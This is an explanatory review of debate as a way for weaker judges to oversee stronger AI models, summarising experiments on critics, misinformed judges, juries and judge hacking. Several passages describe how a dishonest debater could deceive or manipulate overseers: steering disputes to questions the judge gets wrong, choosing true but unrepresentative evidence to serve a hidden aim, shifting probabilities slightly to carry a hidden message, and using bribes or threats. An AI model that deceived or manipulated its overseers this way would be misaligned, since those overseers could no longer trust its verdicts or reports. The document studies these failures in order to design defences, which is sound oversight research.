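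A useful critic must classify answers better than the judge does, and the judge must check its claims. The three successful pairings met both conditions. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had at most a slight advantage over the judge. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken, and they summarised its disagreement without testing it.

Parity between the debaters was the same in all five pairings, so it can't explain the difference. The ease of finding faults can't explain it either, because every debater was better at checking solutions (76 to 91 per cent accuracy) than at writing them (60 to 74 per cent). The equal-capability reply relies on a similar advantage, but this one made no difference when the judge could check answers just as well or didn't use what the critic offered.

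The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone. It also didn't test a dishonest critic. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and its mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. A judge that follows its critic this closely does well if the critic is honest, but it might do badly with a dishonest critic unless its own checking protected it.

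The judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals the worse error in training, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

The critic's opening statement had nearly all of the debate's effect on the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the openings gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A rebuttal did help a weakened judge in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because the critic there was inventing errors that the proposer could rebut.

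A judge can also understand every statement in a debate and still not know what follows from them. A participant in an online discussion of debate's rules gave the example of judges who can add only two numbers at a time. Suppose Alice states a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers, and Bob repeatedly halves the disputed part of the list until she misstates the sum of a single pair. The judge has then checked only two of the numbers and learned almost nothing directly about the total. To rule for Bob, the judge has to reason that Alice would never have needed a false claim if her total had been right. That reasoning is sound for skilled debaters, but early in training Alice might blunder while defending a correct total.

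### With and without a hidden text

Earlier experiments conflict on whether debate helps weak judges, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate helped both model and human judges, and the humans judged better than the models in every format. Most wrong verdicts in the debates came from the honest debater arguing poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations, as Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

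*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, according to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

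In experiments with hidden texts, the honest debater can quote the text to the judge. Better reasoning is harder to convey because the judge has to follow it. These experiments therefore show that an honest debater can supply a missing fact, but they provide less evidence about whether a judge can use an argument that the judge could not have thought of. The three successful pairings in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues are better evidence of that, though only for answers that a program can check.

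### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change a judge's mind when the judge starts out wrong. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a text that the judge couldn't see. They argued about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

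Each topic had ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The false statements fitted a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the judges in each condition held the true general belief and half held the false one. Judges chose between the two statements in a pair, read three turns of up to 100 words from each debater, and chose again.

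| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The model judges in this table had no false beliefs put into their prompts.

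The human result modestly favours debate. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, and with a group of that size the true figure after debate could plausibly be from about 47 to 68 per cent, while honesty has an advantage only above 50. These judges also began about nine points below the even split that the design aimed for, so part of their rise may be a return to the average. In consultancy, the score fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy is small enough to be due to chance.

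Human judges may also do well partly because they know things the models don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They concluded that part of the success probably came from this extra knowledge, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Carro and colleagues limited this problem by choosing unfamiliar topics and recording what judges believed beforehand.

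They also used the prompt to give model judges true or false general beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, average accuracy hardly changed, but it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent for judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent for judges with a false one. The misinformed judges became less accurate even though the honest debater was as skilled as the dishonest one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the accuracy of misinformed judges rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, though about four in five still chose the false statement.

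These artificial beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may have been following only the first instruction. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. If so, the good results with hidden texts won't carry over to questions people are confidently wrong about.

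### How a consistent error becomes a winning strategy

Through training, debaters can learn to exploit a judge's bias that would otherwise cause only occasional wrong verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

Recursion makes a small bias in the judge dangerous. Suppose a large question breaks down into 1,000 small ones, and the judge always gets the same ten wrong and the rest right. If the small question were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But Alice, who has to make a false claim somewhere, can arrange her argument so that the falsehood is one of those ten. An honest Bob finds it and correctly directs the dispute there, but his skill does not help him, because the judge gets that question wrong and rules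 for Alice.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same pressure in research done by AI agents. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The others are contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

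*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a way to make debate tolerate such errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

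For example, suppose Alice needs 60 of 100 human judgments in her favour to establish her conclusion, and she gets 64. She still wins if Bob may overturn three, which leaves her with 61, but loses if he may overturn five, which leaves her with 59. An argument that needs all 100 judgments fails if Bob may overturn even one. This rule therefore favours arguments with some slack, as does the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

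It is hard to decide which questions the fraction refers to. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer every dispute towards strange questions from the remaining 1 per cent. A reader of the post pointed out a problem for honest debaters too. If Bob may change the answers to 1 per cent of a million possible questions, he can change 10,000 answers, including all 100 that an argument rests on.

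Developers could instead measure the fraction on the questions where debates actually end. They can list these questions from the debates, but they don't have correct answers for many of them. One suggestion in the discussion was to have larger teams with more expertise and time check a sample. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which would set the margin by what keeps debate useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

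### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of seven is right 71 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98 per cent of the time. But if a bias lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent on some question, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. A majority of seven is then right 29 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only 2 per cent.

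Using diverse judges gives a lying debater fewer questions to exploit. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on 5 per cent of questions. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 5 per cent. If the judges' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7 per cent. This is a large improvement against a debater that doesn't choose its questions, but a trained debater would look for the remaining 0.7 per cent.

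Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury with the same debates. For human judges, they calculated what groups would have decided by voting, and also had groups talk before giving their answers:

| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | none held |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none held |
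| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between a person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in the human experiments, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the jury. In the combined data from single judges and discussion groups, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading the debate. Majority voting raised this by about one percentage point and weighted voting by about four.

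Weighting votes by confidence helps because confident judges were more often right. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75 per cent of the time, though only 27.6 per cent of judgments were that confident. Nobody had trained these debaters against a jury. If developers did, and confident votes counted for more, training would reward debaters for making judges confident in wrong answers.

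UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether supervision would improve with confidence weighting, pooling several people's answers, and letting those people talk first. These results tentatively support weighting, but discussion among people who had already read the debate added nothing.

Juries of models did worse. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with true beliefs in their prompts and some with false ones, reached 53.8 per cent accuracy by majority vote and 55.3 per cent by weighted vote, not significantly better than before the debate. Seven copies were no better than three. Making three copies agree on a verdict reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

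Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies of a single model from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The difference came from which answers judges in the minority abandoned. Among the copies, they gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues say that the result for identical judges could challenge the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

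That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because none of these judges was trying to deceive the others. Identical judges may simply have followed the majority. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency bandwagon bias and examines it in groups of model judges. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so either the different models or the different personas could explain their advantage.

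In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions about debates between different models. The researchers considered this poor reliability and did not base their main conclusions on the jury's verdicts.

None of these studies tests a jury against a debater that searches for the jury's weak spots. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned them and didn't know what the judges believed. The results therefore apply to average questions, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that the worst questions a debater could reach are crucial.

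### True statements that mislead

A debater can mislead the judge without saying anything false. If its selection of facts would lead to the wrong verdict, an equally informed opponent has a strong incentive to supply the missing ones, as the residents do in the factory emissions example. Holland and colleagues describe a case that this remedy doesn't address, in which the verdict is right and every claim is accurate, but the debater chooses its evidence to change what the judge believes about something else.

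In their example, Alice argues that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. The bridge has 40 defects, 20 from poor maintenance and 20 from bad design, and any five would prove that it is unsafe. Alice presents five maintenance defects. If she had picked five defects at random, all five would come from maintenance only about once in 42 tries, so a judge who takes them as a fair sample will wrongly conclude that maintenance is the main cause.

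Bob also knows about the design defects, but he is arguing that the bridge is safe, and mentioning 20 more defects would damage his case. Making him more capable wouldn't change this, because the game rewards him for correcting errors that affect the verdict, and this error doesn't.

Holland and colleagues write the debater's aim as

*U* = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures success at the official task, Ψ measures the hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about it. If many different arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that best serves Ψ at almost no cost to Φ.

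They prove that this can happen in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob may challenge it. Alice shifts each probability slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. When the sensitivity *K* is 1, she can shift each probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Her chance of winning against an honest Bob then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the task itself gives a "yes".

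The proof guarantees that she can convey an amount of information that grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. With a shift of 1/2,400, the product of the two reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps, so this channel matters mainly in very long debates. As the bridge example shows, arguments in ordinary language leave far more room for choice than the fourth decimal place of a probability, but nobody has measured how much of that room trained debaters use.

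As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a consistent bias across many steps as well as a large error in one. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps but a consistent bias adds up, so averaging over *W* steps reveals a bias smaller by a factor of √*W*. A window of 256 steps can expose a shift of 1/2,400. Under this rule, a debater who reports honestly still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and one with a detectable bias wins less than 1 per cent. The judge has to audit a whole window of steps instead of one.

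The remedy works because it rewards Bob for pointing out the lean. For the bridge, a similar rule might reward him for showing that Alice's evidence was unrepresentative, even if her conclusion was right. The judge would then need to know what a representative selection looks like, which is much harder to define for defects than for probabilities.

### When a warning helps

Proponents of debate argue that if one debater tries to manipulate the judge, the other can warn the judge. This should work well for some kinds of manipulation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or might use bribes and threats. These bribes and threats could work even if the debater couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed it could. An equally capable opponent can explain why the promise or threat is empty, and a judge who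 understands the explanation is no longer vulnerable to it.

A warning is less useful if the manipulation impairs the judge's ability to weigh it. In an online discussion of debate, one participant compared this to a flaw in network software that lets a malicious message take over a computer. If the judge keeps reading, nothing the opponent writes afterwards will help. Another participant suggested having the judge stop reading as soon as one debater asks, and giving that debater a 25 per cent chance of winning. But then a manipulator would win 75 per cent of the time even when its opponent caught it.

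No other fixed figure would solve the problem. Let *w* be the chance of winning that a debater gets for issuing a warning. A manipulator whose opponent warns the judge wins with probability 1 − *w*, and a debater in an honest contest wins about half the time. Manipulation therefore lowers a debater's chance of winning only if *w* is above one half. But then every debater gains by issuing a warning immediately, whether or not the opponent has done anything wrong.

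To deter both manipulation and false accusations, the judge has to examine warnings and uphold more than half of the true ones and fewer than half of the false ones. A judge who upholds 80 per cent of true warnings and 60 per cent of false ones would deter manipulation but encourage false accusations. The weakened judge in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues often upheld false accusations.

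Judges can best tell true warnings from false ones when the warnings include something they can check. In the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, critics gave the judge an input on which a program failed, or a puzzle detail that the proposed rule didn't fit. An opponent in a debate can similarly show that a quotation is false or produce a study that the other side left out. Equal capability is valuable here because the opponent has to find the decisive item before the judge can check it.

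A warning about the judge's bias gives the judge much less to check. Either debater can say, "You believe this only because it fits what you already thought," and a biased judge is badly placed to decide which of them is right. The misinformed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were shown the true case and still moved away from it. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, so the honest debater couldn't address the mistaken belief directly. An experiment that gave both debaters this information would show whether it helps the honest one correct the judge more than it helps the liar mislead the judge.
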